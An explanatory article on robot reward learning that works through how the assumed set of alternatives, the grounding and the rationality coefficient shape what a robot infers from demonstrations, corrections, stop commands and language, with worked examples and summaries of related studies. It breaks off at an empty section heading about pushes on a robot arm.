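# What a person could have done instead: the alternatives assumed when machines learn from corrections, stop commands, language and demonstrations

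## How a human act is read as a choice

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses people's actions to infer what they want, instead of following an objective written by an engineer. Engineers turned to it because written objectives tend to go wrong. A rule that works in the rooms where its designer tested it may produce bad behaviour in another room. The program may learn from a person guiding a robot arm through a task, picking the better of two recorded runs, pushing the arm aside, giving an order in English, or hitting the off switch.

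Each of these acts is informative only by comparison with other acts the person could have chosen. For example, a household robot is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop when its owner presses the off switch. If the owner's only other option was to let the robot carry on, the press is evidence that the owner would rather the robot stop where it is than finish what it was doing. If the owner could also have nudged the arm to one side, the press is evidence of something more, perhaps that no nearby path was acceptable either. If the owner tripped and fell against the switch, the press wasn't a choice, so the robot has nothing to learn from it.

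*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general method on this observation. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made roughly in line with what the person wants. Anyone who uses the method has to state what the options were and what robot behaviour each one stands for. A choice is implicit when nobody showed the person the alternatives, such as "off" and "carry on" for the owner of the coffee robot, so the learner must assume them.

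### The parts of the model

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a robot passes through in one run of a task. A reward function assigns each trajectory a number for how much the person wants it, and the robot has to infer this function. To narrow the search, most studies assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as its length or its distance from the laptop. If φ(ξ) is the list of features of a trajectory ξ, and w is the list of weights, the reward is w·φ(ξ), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Learning the reward then means learning the weights, for instance how much the owner cares about the laptop compared with a quick delivery.

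The choice set, C, contains the alternatives the person chose from, including the one they chose. The grounding, ψ, maps each alternative to the robot trajectory it stands for, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The model needs a grounding because a reward function scores only trajectories. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the sentence "Do not go over the water", which has no reward until somebody decides which trajectories it stands for.

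Their paper tabulates the choice set and the grounding for ten kinds of feedback. Five of them matter most here:

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What each alternative stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | That trajectory itself |
| Correction by pushing | Every displacement of the robot's joints that the person could have applied | The robot's own trajectory, smoothly deformed to fit the displacement |
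| Stopping | Switching off, or doing nothing | Off: the trajectory so far, then standing still until time runs out. Nothing: the trajectory the robot was going to follow |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense in the setting | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, each equally likely |

The person sees the whole choice set only in a comparison. In the other rows the learner fills it in, which is useful because nobody can lay out every possible path for inspection, yet a person who demonstrates one path has in some sense weighed it against the rest. Jeon and colleagues also call an implicit set "risky", since nobody observes it and "we may get it wrong", which would likely make inference worse. In their statement on the paper's wider effects, they add that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written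 by hand.

The entries in the table are modelling decisions, and other researchers have made different ones. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, give a correction a choice set of two, the corrected trajectory and the original. Jeon and colleagues include the same model but list it separately from corrections, as "improvement". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lets a correction add the difference between the original trajectory and any other, so the person could in principle have corrected the robot into doing anything. A reviewer of the 2020 paper for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, also questioned the model of language, asking why an instruction should stand for a uniform distribution when a phrase such as "prefer to avoid water" favours some trajectories without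 ruling any out.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that several of these sets of alternatives, especially the one for demonstrations, are very large or infinite, so a learner cannot use them directly. If a robot can move in eight directions on a grid, there are about 4 × 10³¹ possible sequences of 35 moves. In practice, a programmer replaces the full set with a smaller one, which adds another assumption about what the person could have done.

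### From a choice to a belief

Next the model needs a rule for how people choose. A perfectly rational person would always take the option with the highest reward. Real people slip, so Jeon and colleagues use a softer rule. They model the person as Boltzmann-rational, which is to say that the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its reward times a coefficient β (beta). For a chosen option a, under reward function r:

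P(a | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(a))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The denominator sums over every option c in the choice set, which is everything the learner supposes the person might have done. The choice set appears only there, since the numerator depends on what the person did. When an option stands for a distribution over trajectories, its reward is the average over that distribution.

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one of two options is better by one unit of reward. With β = 0 the person picks it half the time, with β = 1 they pick it 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99%.

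Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula by assuming that a person satisfices, Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough, and on average falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount. Of the many patterns of choice with that average, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. A smaller shortfall gives a larger β. Economists derive the same formula differently, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Economists assume that the person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and takes whichever looks best. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit model.

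Neither derivation is evidence that people behave this way. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the whole inference depends on the equation describing human choices well, and asked how well it had fitted them in experiments. Another complained that the model leaves out effort. This can matter a good deal, because a person who lets a small fault pass may have thought it wasn't worth the effort to correct. Jeon and colleagues remark in a footnote that the model could let the person trade off the robot's reward against their own effort, but their main equations don't include this.

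The robot uses the formula to infer a person's reward function from their choice. It begins with a prior, a probability for each reward function it considers possible. It multiplies each of these by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the observed choice, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, the robot's updated probabilities for the reward functions. If the person's acts are independent given the reward function, the robot can multiply their probabilities to combine several acts, such as a demonstration and a later push, in one calculation.

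As β grows without limit, every option except the best one drops to a probability of zero. The observed choice then becomes a list of inequalities: whatever the chosen option stands for must have at least as much reward as whatever each alternative stands for. With a linear reward, each alternative c contributes the condition

w·(φ(a) − φ(c)) ≥ 0

where φ(a) and φ(c) are the features of the trajectories that the two options stand for. Each condition slices the space of possible weights with a flat cut and discards one side. Larian and colleagues use this version to compare kinds of feedback in a small test environment. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the smallest region of weights still possible, because one demonstration brings many inequalities, while one comparison, correction or emergency stop brings only one. The person performed a single path each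 time. The many inequalities come from other moves that the learner supposes the person could have made along the way, so much of what a demonstration teaches depends on the assumed set being right.

### Which way one act moves the weights

For a linear reward and any finite β, a short calculation gives the direction in which a single act pushes the weights. The learner is looking for weights that make the observed choice probable. Taking the logarithm of the choice probability turns the fraction into a difference:

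log P(a) = β w·φ(a) − log Σ exp(β w·φ(c))

If an option stands for a distribution over trajectories, φ is the average of their features. This works because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

Now differentiate with respect to w. The first term contributes β φ(a). The second contributes the sum of β φ(c) exp(β w·φ(c)) over all options, divided by the sum of the exponentials. But any one exponential divided by that sum is just P(c), the probability that the model gives to option c. So:

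gradient = β × [φ(a) − Σ P(c) φ(c)]

The gradient of the log-likelihood is beta times the difference between the features of the chosen option and the average features expected over the choice set. The learner therefore raises the weight on any feature the chosen option had more of than expected and lowers the weight on any it had less of. If the person chose a path 40 centimetres from the laptop and the expected average was 25, the weight on distance goes up. If the expected average were 60, the same path would push the weight down.

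*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) credits the version of this result for demonstrations to Ziebart and co-workers in 2008. (Inverse reinforcement learning means learning a reward from demonstrations.) *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states it as the average features of the demonstrations minus the average features of the learner's current policy, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works through the derivation for tasks in which the person picks one action after another. In economics, Bierlaire's course notes on the logit model report, from McFadden's 1974 work, that when the utility is linear in its parameters, the log-likelihood has no local maxima under weak conditions. A learner that keeps following the gradient uphill therefore won't get stuck at a lesser peak. But this guarantee applies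 to whichever choice set the learner has assumed. With a wrong set, the learner reaches a different maximum just as easily, so easy convergence is no sign that the set is right.

The rule also shows that an error in the features is harmless if it is the same for every option. Suppose height above the desk is one of the features, and a sensor reads every height 10 centimetres too high. The height of the chosen path and the expected average both rise by 10, so the difference between them doesn't change. For any weights w, adding an error d to the features of every option multiplies each exponential in the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(β w·d), so the choice probabilities and the posterior don't change.

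Suppose instead that the sensor is accurate for a moving arm and 10 centimetres out for a stationary one. The error then affects "off" but not "carry on", which changes the difference between them, and the learner adjusts its weights to explain a contrast that doesn't exist. An error that stretches all the differences by a common factor k is milder, because it has the same effect as multiplying β by k. A single act still moves the weights in the right direction from a neutral start, but by the wrong amount.

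### The smallest reversal

Errors in the choice set change the average in the gradient rule, and a bad enough error changes the sign of the whole expression. This can happen even with a single feature. Suppose the feature is either wanted (weight +1) or unwanted (weight −1), the learner starts with even odds, and β is 1. The person actually wants the feature, but can only leave things as they are (feature value 0) or make them worse (−1). They choose 0.

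With the right set of options, the rewards are 0 and −1 if the feature is wanted, and the person picks the first option with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 0.73. If the feature is unwanted, the rewards are 0 and +1, and that probability is exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 0.27. With even prior odds, the learner's posterior probability of "wanted" after the person picks the first option is 0.73.

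If the learner instead assumes that the options were 0 and +1, the person seems to have turned down a chance to have more of the feature. The two probabilities swap, and the learner gives "wanted" a probability of 0.27.

| Set that the learner assumes | Probability of picking 0 if wanted | Probability of picking 0 if unwanted | Posterior for "wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1 (the actual set) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
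| 0 and +1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| −1, 0 and +1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

This follows from the gradient rule. At a starting weight of zero, the learner treats all options as equally likely, so the person's 0 is above the average for the actual set (−0.5) but below the average for the wrong set (+0.5). If the assumed set contains all three options, the average is 0 and the act does not change the weight.

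Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found the same reversal in simulated grid worlds with longer paths and more features. They trace the worst cases to one condition, in which the person's choice has the lowest true reward of any option in the set the learner assumed. The 0 in the example meets this condition because the learner assumes that +1 is the only other option.

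More evidence makes the error worse. If the person picks 0 three times in a row, the learner with the wrong set gives "wanted" a probability of only 0.05. The learner can detect the error if the person picks −1, an option it believed did not exist, and a person with β = 1 will do this by mistake about a quarter of the time. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot that sees such an "impossible" act should fall back on a safe default behaviour. A person who never makes mistakes will never pick −1, so the robot will get no such warning.

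The same arithmetic shows how the disagreement about corrections changes what is inferred from the same push. Suppose a push takes the feature from 0 to +1 and leaves everything else as before. If the choice set holds just those two outcomes, the posterior probability that the person wanted the feature is 0.73. If the person could also have pushed the other way, to −1, it is 0.88, because they passed over something worse. If they could instead have pushed harder, to +2, it is 0.50, because a person who wanted the feature could have had more of it.

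### A wrong set, a wrong grounding and a wrong beta

The learner's model of the person can have the wrong choice set, grounding or β, and the gradient rule shows how these errors differ.

The actual set, C_H, is what the person could really have done or considered, and the assumed set, C_R, is what the robot supposes they could have done. A wrong choice set is any mismatch between the two. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a supermarket that stocks two packs of peanuts, one flashy and expensive, the other dull and cheap, with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it, so the actual set has one member. The chosen pack's features minus the average over that set is zero, so the purchase gives no information about the shopper's taste. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs observes the purchase correctly but averages over the wrong set, which gives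 it a gradient in favour of flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Economists have known about this problem for decades. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) notes that the analysis of discrete choices since McFadden has assumed that the researcher observes the choice set, but that in practice, as Manski had written by 1977, the researcher often doesn't. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the extreme case, as with the peanuts, in which the make-up of the set entirely determines the choice, so the choice reveals nothing about preferences. It adds that the same hidden traits may shape both what people want and which options they notice, so a researcher can't treat the gaps in attention as random. Robot studies could easily run into this complication too. Zeng and colleagues, who apply the same choice model to the training of language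 models, list the need for complete information about the choice set among its limitations.

A learner can also have the right set of options but a wrong grounding, meaning that it is wrong about what the options stand for. In the earlier example, the person picked 0 over −1. If the learner correctly identifies both options and the person's choice, but grounds the rejected option at +1, the posterior for "wanted" is 0.27, the same as with the wrong set. A wrong grounding can also misplace the chosen option, which a wrong set cannot do. If the learner correctly grounds the rejected option at −1 but grounds the chosen one at −2, the posterior is again 0.27.

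What an option stands for depends on what the person expected it to bring about, and a robot may have little information about that. For example, experiments suggest that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations, so in Jeon and colleagues' table a scolding stands for the trajectory the person had expected, which the robot may never have seen. Correcting the set of options requires finding out what the person was able to do and noticed they could do, whereas correcting the grounding requires finding out what they thought would happen next. A wrong grounding is also harder to detect, because the person's acts may all be in the set.

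When there is only one kind of feedback, a wrong β is usually the mildest of the three errors. In the one-feature example with the right set, any positive β leaves "wanted" ahead, at 0.52 when β = 0.1 and 0.99 when β = 5. β and the weights appear in the formula only as a product, so a learner that doubles β can fit the same choices equally well by halving every weight, which leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. This no longer holds when the prior restricts how large the weights can be, or when the learner combines several kinds of feedback. If β is too high for pushes and too low for words, clumsy pushes will outweigh clear instructions.

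The NeurIPS reviewers also asked in 2020 how much damage this does. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examined the question in simulations and in a study with human participants. Overestimating people's rationality made the learned reward much less accurate and greatly increased regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the learned one. Fitting β to real data for each kind of feedback, instead of using a default value, improved learning, even when people deviated systematically from the Boltzmann model.

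An inflated β also magnifies the other two errors. The learner that assumed options of 0 and +1 gave "wanted" a probability of 0.27 at β = 1. At β = 5 that probability is less than 0.01, and at β = 0.1 it is 0.475, which is close to even odds. A low β therefore gives some protection against a mistaken choice set, but the robot then learns almost as little from the acts it reads correctly.

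## Demonstrations the person could not have given

Some people who use wheelchairs control a robot arm with a joystick, and they can teach the arm a task by steering it through the motions a few times. To carry a cup of coffee, for example, the user must coordinate the arm's many joints to keep the cup level. An expert can do this, but a beginner may only manage to stop the cup from turning over, and will spill most of the coffee in every demonstration. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) ask what the robot should learn from the beginner, who wants the same thing as the expert but can't show it.

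Standard inverse reinforcement learning gets this wrong because its choice set for a demonstration contains every trajectory the robot can execute, as in the table by Jeon and colleagues. Many of these trajectories keep the cup level, so the robot treats the beginner as someone who could have kept the coffee in the cup and chose not to.

### Two rewards, "upright" and "spill"

Jonnavittula and Losey consider a robot that starts by giving equal odds to two opposite rewards. "Upright" is higher when less coffee spills from the cup, and "spill" is higher when more does. The user can't spill less than 75% of the coffee, so they demonstrate a path that spills 75%.

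Suppose each quarter of a cup counts for one unit of reward, β is 1, and the robot assumes that the user chose among five paths, which spill 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the coffee. Under "upright" these paths have rewards of 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, so the probability of choosing the 75% path is exp(−3) divided by the sum of the five exponentials, or 0.03. Under "spill" the rewards run from 0 to 4 and the probability is 0.23. A person who wants to spill is therefore about seven times as likely to give this demonstration, and the posterior for "upright" drops to 0.12.

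| Paths the robot assumes were available | Probability of the 75% path under "upright" | Under "spill" | Posterior for "upright" after one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% spilled | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 75 and 100% (the actual set) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 75% only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing β doesn't help. With the five-path set, "spill" is exp(2β) times as likely as "upright" after one demonstration, so "spill" is more likely for every positive β.

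The user's skill, however, can reverse the odds. If a user can't spill less than 25%, the same robot with the same five paths gives "upright" a probability of 0.88. The robot would therefore reach opposite conclusions about two people who both want a level cup, because one of them is better with a joystick.

Most robots learn a weight for each feature rather than choosing between two ready-made rewards. Under the gradient rule, the weight stops changing when the average spill expected over the assumed set equals the spill in the demonstration. With the five paths, this happens at about +0.57 per quarter cup, because a person with that taste would spill 75% on average. A robot that then maximises the learned reward will spill the whole cup, which is worse than what the user showed it. With the actual set, which contains only the 75% and 100% spills, the average stays above 75% at any finite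 weight. The weight therefore becomes more and more negative until the prior stops it, and the robot learns to spill as little as it can.

### Sets that are too large and sets that are too small

Jonnavittula and Losey expect a robot to get the set wrong whatever it does, because users' abilities vary so much. They therefore compare two errors. The robot may overestimate the person, assuming a set with everything they could do and more, or underestimate them, assuming a set with only part of what they could do.

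The proofs rest on three assumptions. First, the person is perfectly rational (β grows without limit) and always gives the best trajectory they can. Second, the assumed set includes the demonstrated trajectory, which the robot can easily add after seeing it. Third, no two trajectories have the same reward. Under these assumptions, learning consists of ruling out every reward function under which another trajectory in the assumed set has a higher reward than the demonstration.

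The more alternatives a robot assumes the person had, the more rewards it can rule out. This gives the first proposition, that a robot that overestimates what the person could have demonstrated ends up at least as confident as one that knows the actual set, and a robot that underestimates it ends up at most as confident. Jonnavittula and Losey measure confidence by the Shannon entropy of the posterior, which is zero when the robot is certain and highest when all rewards are equally likely. They call the overconfident robot "risk-seeking" and the underconfident one "risk-averse".

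The second and third propositions concern the worst cases. If the assumed set is too large, it may contain a trajectory that beats the demonstration under the true reward. The robot then rules out the true reward, and it can assign a probability of 1 to a wrong reward if the demonstration is the best trajectory under that reward. Further demonstrations can't correct this, because a reward with a probability of zero stays at zero. If the set is too small, the robot never rules out the true reward, because the best trajectory in a large set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it. But the smaller set may contain only the demonstration, in which case the robot can't rule out any reward and learns nothing, as in the last row of the table.

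These results depend heavily on the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the one-feature example earlier, adding a third option to the actual set lowered the posterior from 0.73 to 0.50, so a larger set made the learner less confident, contrary to the first proposition. The guarantee for small sets also fails if the person makes a mistake. Suppose a user can spill 50, 75 or 100%, wants to spill as little as possible, and spills 75% by mistake. A robot that assumes the user could choose only the 50% and 75% paths will give "spill" a probability of 0.73.

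The coffee example doesn't quite fit the proofs either. The 75% path isn't the best of the five under "upright" or under "spill", so a robot that assumes the person is perfectly rational would rule out both. It could become certain of a wrong reward only if there were another candidate, such as "spill exactly three-quarters". The claim about entropy also requires fairly even prior odds. If one reward starts at 0.98 and two others at 0.01 each, ruling out the first leaves the robot less certain. Researchers still disagree about whether small sets of alternatives are safer in general. The propositions establish only that, with a flawless teacher, assuming too small a set won't make the robot rule out the true reward.

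### Waiting for the person to reveal their limits

A robot could avoid guessing what else the person could have done by using only the demonstrations it has seen. Each one is something the person can do, so enough of them might cover all the alternatives. But people who are teaching try to give good demonstrations, and the robot needs to see bad ones too. The beginner's 75% path is evidence for "upright" only in comparison with a path that spills more.

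Jonnavittula and Losey's fourth proposition puts a limit on how often the robot will see one. Let n be the number of trajectories the person can give, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let N be the number of demonstrations. The probability that the worst trajectory appears at least once is no more than

1 − [(n − 2 + exp(β)) / (n − 1 + exp(β))]^N

For example, a user with a β of 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over completely. The probability that they flip it on any one attempt is 1/(1 + exp(5)), or about 0.7%. After 50 demonstrations, the robot has at most a 29% chance of having seen a flip. It would take 104 demonstrations for that limit to reach 50%. If the user had 100 possible trajectories instead of two, the limit after 50 demonstrations would fall to 18%.

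People rarely have the patience for this. In Jonnavittula and Losey's own study, each person gave three to five demonstrations of a task. Five demonstrations would give a 3% chance in the two-path example. The problem is worse with better teachers, because a higher β makes the bad path rarer.

### Alternatives built from the demonstration

Since the person won't reveal the worse alternatives, Jonnavittula and Losey have the robot construct them. They assume a person could have given any trajectory that is similar to their demonstration or simpler to produce. The robot starts with the demonstrations and adds versions of each that it alters in one of three ways.

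The simplest way for the robot to alter a demonstration is to add noise, which deforms the path slightly at random, as if the user had pressed the joystick up when they meant to press right.

Another is to use fewer commands. Let U be a sequence of joystick inputs and g(U) the trajectory that results from it. The robot looks for the inputs that minimise

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

where ξ is the demonstration. The first term keeps the new trajectory close to the demonstrated one. The second penalises the total amount of input, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is roughly what the user would have produced with less effort and attention.

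The third alteration makes the inputs steadier by replacing the penalty on total input with a penalty on how much the input changes from one moment to the next, λ Σ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖². Guiding a cup often means shifting it, rotating it upright and shifting it again, and holding the joystick still is easier than switching repeatedly.

In the coffee task, the commands that disappear include the small corrections that kept the cup from tipping further, so the altered paths spill more than the demonstration did. The robot puts these paths in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, where they play the same role as the 100% path in the table, and infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright. The method in effect treats the user's effort as evidence, because someone who didn't mind the spill could have skipped the corrections.

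The method assumes that the demonstration shows the limit of what the person can do. Suppose an expert pours out three-quarters of the coffee on purpose, perhaps to fill another mug. If the recorded path is the same as the beginner's, the robot will generate the same alternatives and infer that the expert wanted a level cup, because the method can't distinguish a person who couldn't keep it level from one who didn't want to.

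### Four simulations and ten students

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method on simulated people with different values of β in four games, each of which limits what the person can see or do. In *Lavaworld* the person steers a point towards a goal and tries to avoid lava, but can see only a short distance. In *Cartpole* they balance a pole, and in *Lander* they land a spacecraft. Both games limit how often they can change their input, to mimic human reaction times. In *Swarm* they take three race cars through an obstacle course. The cars all move at once, but the person can steer only one at a time.

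The researchers wrote a list of possible rewards for each game and compared their own learner with three others. The first knew the actual set of demonstrations the person could have given. The second used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person could have given any demonstration. The third, adapted from an earlier method called D-REX, compared the demonstration only with noisy versions of itself.

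Their learner worked out what the simulated people wanted despite the poor demonstrations. Compared with the learner that knew the actual set, the Bayesian learner was more confident, while their own learner and the noise-based one were less confident. The first proposition predicts this pattern, and here it appeared with people who made mistakes. The conditions were favourable, though, because the learner started with a short list of rewards that included the right one.

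The study with real people removed that help. Ten students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22, used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. The robot had to infer continuous weights, not pick from a list. The researchers made each of the three tasks hard in a different way:

- Drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm had to rotate around the obstacle, but users could control only the position of its hand.
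- Stack a marker carefully, while the researchers added noise to the robot's motion.
- Carry coffee upright, with the arm's movement tied to its rotation, so that moving the cup across the table also tilted it.

The robot learned from each student's demonstrations using three methods: the Bayesian method, noisy alternatives alone, and the full method. The researchers measured the distance between the true and the learned weights, and the regret of the resulting behaviour. The full method had the lowest error and regret. The Bayesian method reproduced what users had done, including their failures. Noisy alternatives alone weren't enough to reveal what people meant, so the sparser and steadier inputs helped, though the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The students also rated the full method higher in a survey whose questions included whether the robot had learned their objective and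 whether they would trust it. These differences were statistically significant (p < .01).

Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that someone has to tune the settings, such as λ, and that the right values may depend on the environment. Every task in their study put the desired behaviour out of the user's reach, as the method assumes, so the study does not measure how often the robot would misread a capable person. It also recruited students, although the method is meant for people with disabilities, whose limits may be less clear-cut than the ones the researchers built into the tasks.

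### Why an option may be out of reach

The handicaps in these experiments have different causes, and a robot would need different information to allow for each one.

| Cause | Example | How the robot could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A tremor makes it impossible to hold an angle | Compare the same person's control across several tasks |
| Interface | The joystick moves one axis at a time | Read the limits from the design of the device |
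| Reaction time | The user can't change thrusters fast enough | Measure how often their input changes |
| Limited view | The user can't see the lava ahead | Work out what was visible from their position |
| False belief about the dynamics | The user expects the craft to fall more slowly | Observe them on tasks with a known goal |
| Option never considered | The user didn't think about the laptop | Ask them |

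Limits of the interface are the easiest to handle because they are the same for every user, and an engineer can work out which trajectories the device allows. Limits of the body vary from person to person. A person with a limited view could physically have taken the better path, so a list of possible movements won't reveal this limit.

People may also misjudge how their actions affect the world, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies this problem. All the actions are available to the person, but the robot has the wrong grounding. The grounding should link each action to the result the person expected.

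Reddy and colleagues try to infer from people's behaviour what they expect their actions to do. They assume that people choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, but score each action by the outcome they predict. The robot first observes the person on training tasks where it already knows the reward, and looks for a model of the dynamics under which their actions make sense. It then uses this model to infer what they want on new tasks. If the person heads for only one target in training, a model in which they expect any action to take them there can explain everything they do. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several training tasks, or only allow models that predict outcomes possible in the real world.

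In a simulated grid world, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning learned the wrong rewards from people with false beliefs, while the two-stage method learned accurate ones. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Tasks with a known reward are therefore important to the solution, but a robot has none when it meets a new user whose wishes and misconceptions are both unknown.

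They also asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method fitted a model of the physics in which the game ran more slowly than it really did. The researchers used this model to work out where each player was trying to go and to choose the action that would actually take the craft there. With this help, people landed successfully more often and switched between actions more, at 84 actions a minute compared with 18 without it.

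False beliefs may not have been the whole cause. A player who knows the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues note that people may understand the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler model, because the real one is too much to compute. The distinction may not matter for helping a player to land. It matters more for reward learning, which Reddy and colleagues tested only on simulated users, because a robot has to distinguish between a safer landing the player couldn't carry out and one they didn't realise they needed to attempt.

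The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to infer from behaviour alone. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the distance from the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The paper gives each feature its own β for how much attention the person paid to it. If the person paid no attention to a feature, its β is zero and any weight on that feature fits the data equally well.

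In this method, the robot names a feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. To choose the feature, it measures how much each one varies across the existing demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady if they are attending to it. It compares this with the variation in simulated runs that did or didn't optimise the feature, and a language model helps to rule out features that are irrelevant to the task. In a simulated tabletop task, and in a study with people and a real arm, these questions recovered the reward better than random questions or collecting more data.

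This works for options that people overlooked, but it may not help the joystick user. If the control tilts the cup by the same amount every time, the spills will be very consistent, and the robot would interpret that consistency as a sign that the user was being careful. Even if the robot did ask about the tilt, the user's next demonstration would spill the coffee again because the control would still tilt the cup.

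### When the person and the robot have different abilities

Since 2025, researchers have paid a good deal of attention to such mismatches, mainly because they want cheaper training data. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) notes that when a person teaches by remote control, the robot can certainly perform the demonstration, because it has just done so. When people use their own hands or a hand-held gripper, teaching is easier and more natural, but the robot may be unable to copy them.

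Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, point out that people steering a robot by remote control find it hard to hold an exact orientation while moving, or to turn a wrist through several full revolutions, although the robot can easily do both. To widen what a person can demonstrate, they let the operator lock an axis, return to a preset position or run a stored routine, such as unscrewing a lid, by pressing a button while steering. The robot learns when to trigger these aids along with the rest of the task.

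To test this, they took existing recordings of two simulated tasks and inserted the aids by replaying each run. A policy trained on the new recordings fitted a nut onto a peg in 53% of attempts, compared with 37% for the same policy trained on the originals. For putting a mug in a drawer, the rates were 32% and 20%. On a real robot, a policy that had learned to trigger the unscrewing routine succeeded in 14 of 21 attempts, and one that had learned the same motion without the trigger succeeded in 8. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

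The method copies behaviour without inferring a reward, so it needs no assumption about what else the operator could have done. But the same aids could help a reward learner. If the coffee user could lock the cup's orientation, they could actually demonstrate a level path, and the standard assumption would be closer to the truth.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, learn a reward. They assume that the person can take only a subset of the robot's actions, and that the robot may not know which subset. They start from an existing method that scores each state by how soon the person reached the goal from it, and rewards the robot for moving to states with higher scores. That method pushes the score of any state the robot visits on its own towards zero. In effect, it treats states the person never reached as states they rejected, even if their joystick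 couldn't take them there.

Li and colleagues change how the robot scores these unvisited states. If one of the robot's own runs passes between two states with reliable scores, the states in between get intermediate scores. In a small grid world where the demonstrator could move in only four directions and the robot in eight, their method was the only one tested that found the diagonal shortcut. They also trained a real arm to pick up an object, using demonstrations from a joystick that controls one axis at a time. Their policy took 12 seconds, compared with 100 for behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly.

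This approach needs no list of what the person could have done, but it assumes that they reached the right goal and acted as well as their controls allowed. The robot also learns only about progress toward the goal. A tilted cup scores as well as a level one that is equally close to the table, so the robot would learn to deliver the coffee faster and might still spill it. Li and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks with a clear goal state.

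*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps the full set of alternatives but allows for imperfect people. The method keeps every reward under which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most a stated amount, ε. In the five-path coffee example, the user falls three units short under "upright" and one unit short under "spill". If ε is 1, the robot keeps only "spill". If ε is 3, it keeps both and can't tell which is right. If a second user spills 25% and is known to fall at most one unit short, the robot can rule out "spill". Someone still has to know how limited each person is to supply their ε.

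Videos of human hands create the opposite mismatch, because people can do things that robots can't. The 2026 survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* explains that a human hand can move in more ways than most robot hands, so there is no single correct way to translate its movements into a robot's.

Pace, Dan and colleagues (*X-Diffusion*, 2025) give the example of a person who lifts a plate by sliding their fingers under it, while a robot with a simple gripper would do better to push the plate along the table. They train a policy to turn random noise into actions step by step. The policy learns from a human action only at noise levels where a classifier can no longer distinguish it from a robot's, so it learns the general direction of the movement without the finger work. Across five real tasks, each with 5 robot and 100 human demonstrations, this raised average success by 16% compared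 with using all the human data or filtering it by hand.

The method in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to human movements that look unlike anything the robot has yet managed to do. In one simulated test, where half of the demonstrations were too fast for the robot, it reached the goal in 90% of trials with this weighting, 15% without it, and 20% with a weighting designed for poor-quality demonstrations. The method trains a network to distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and rewards the robot for movements the network misclassifies as demonstrations. It therefore compares the demonstrations with what the robot does now, rather than with anything else the person could have done.

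Neither method tries to infer why the person lifted the plate. To infer the reason, a robot would have to compare the lift with other things a human hand could have done, such as pushing the plate. If the robot instead compared it with every motion its gripper could make, it would repeat the mistake made with the joystick user, and those motions wouldn't include the lift.

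## A push on a robot arm

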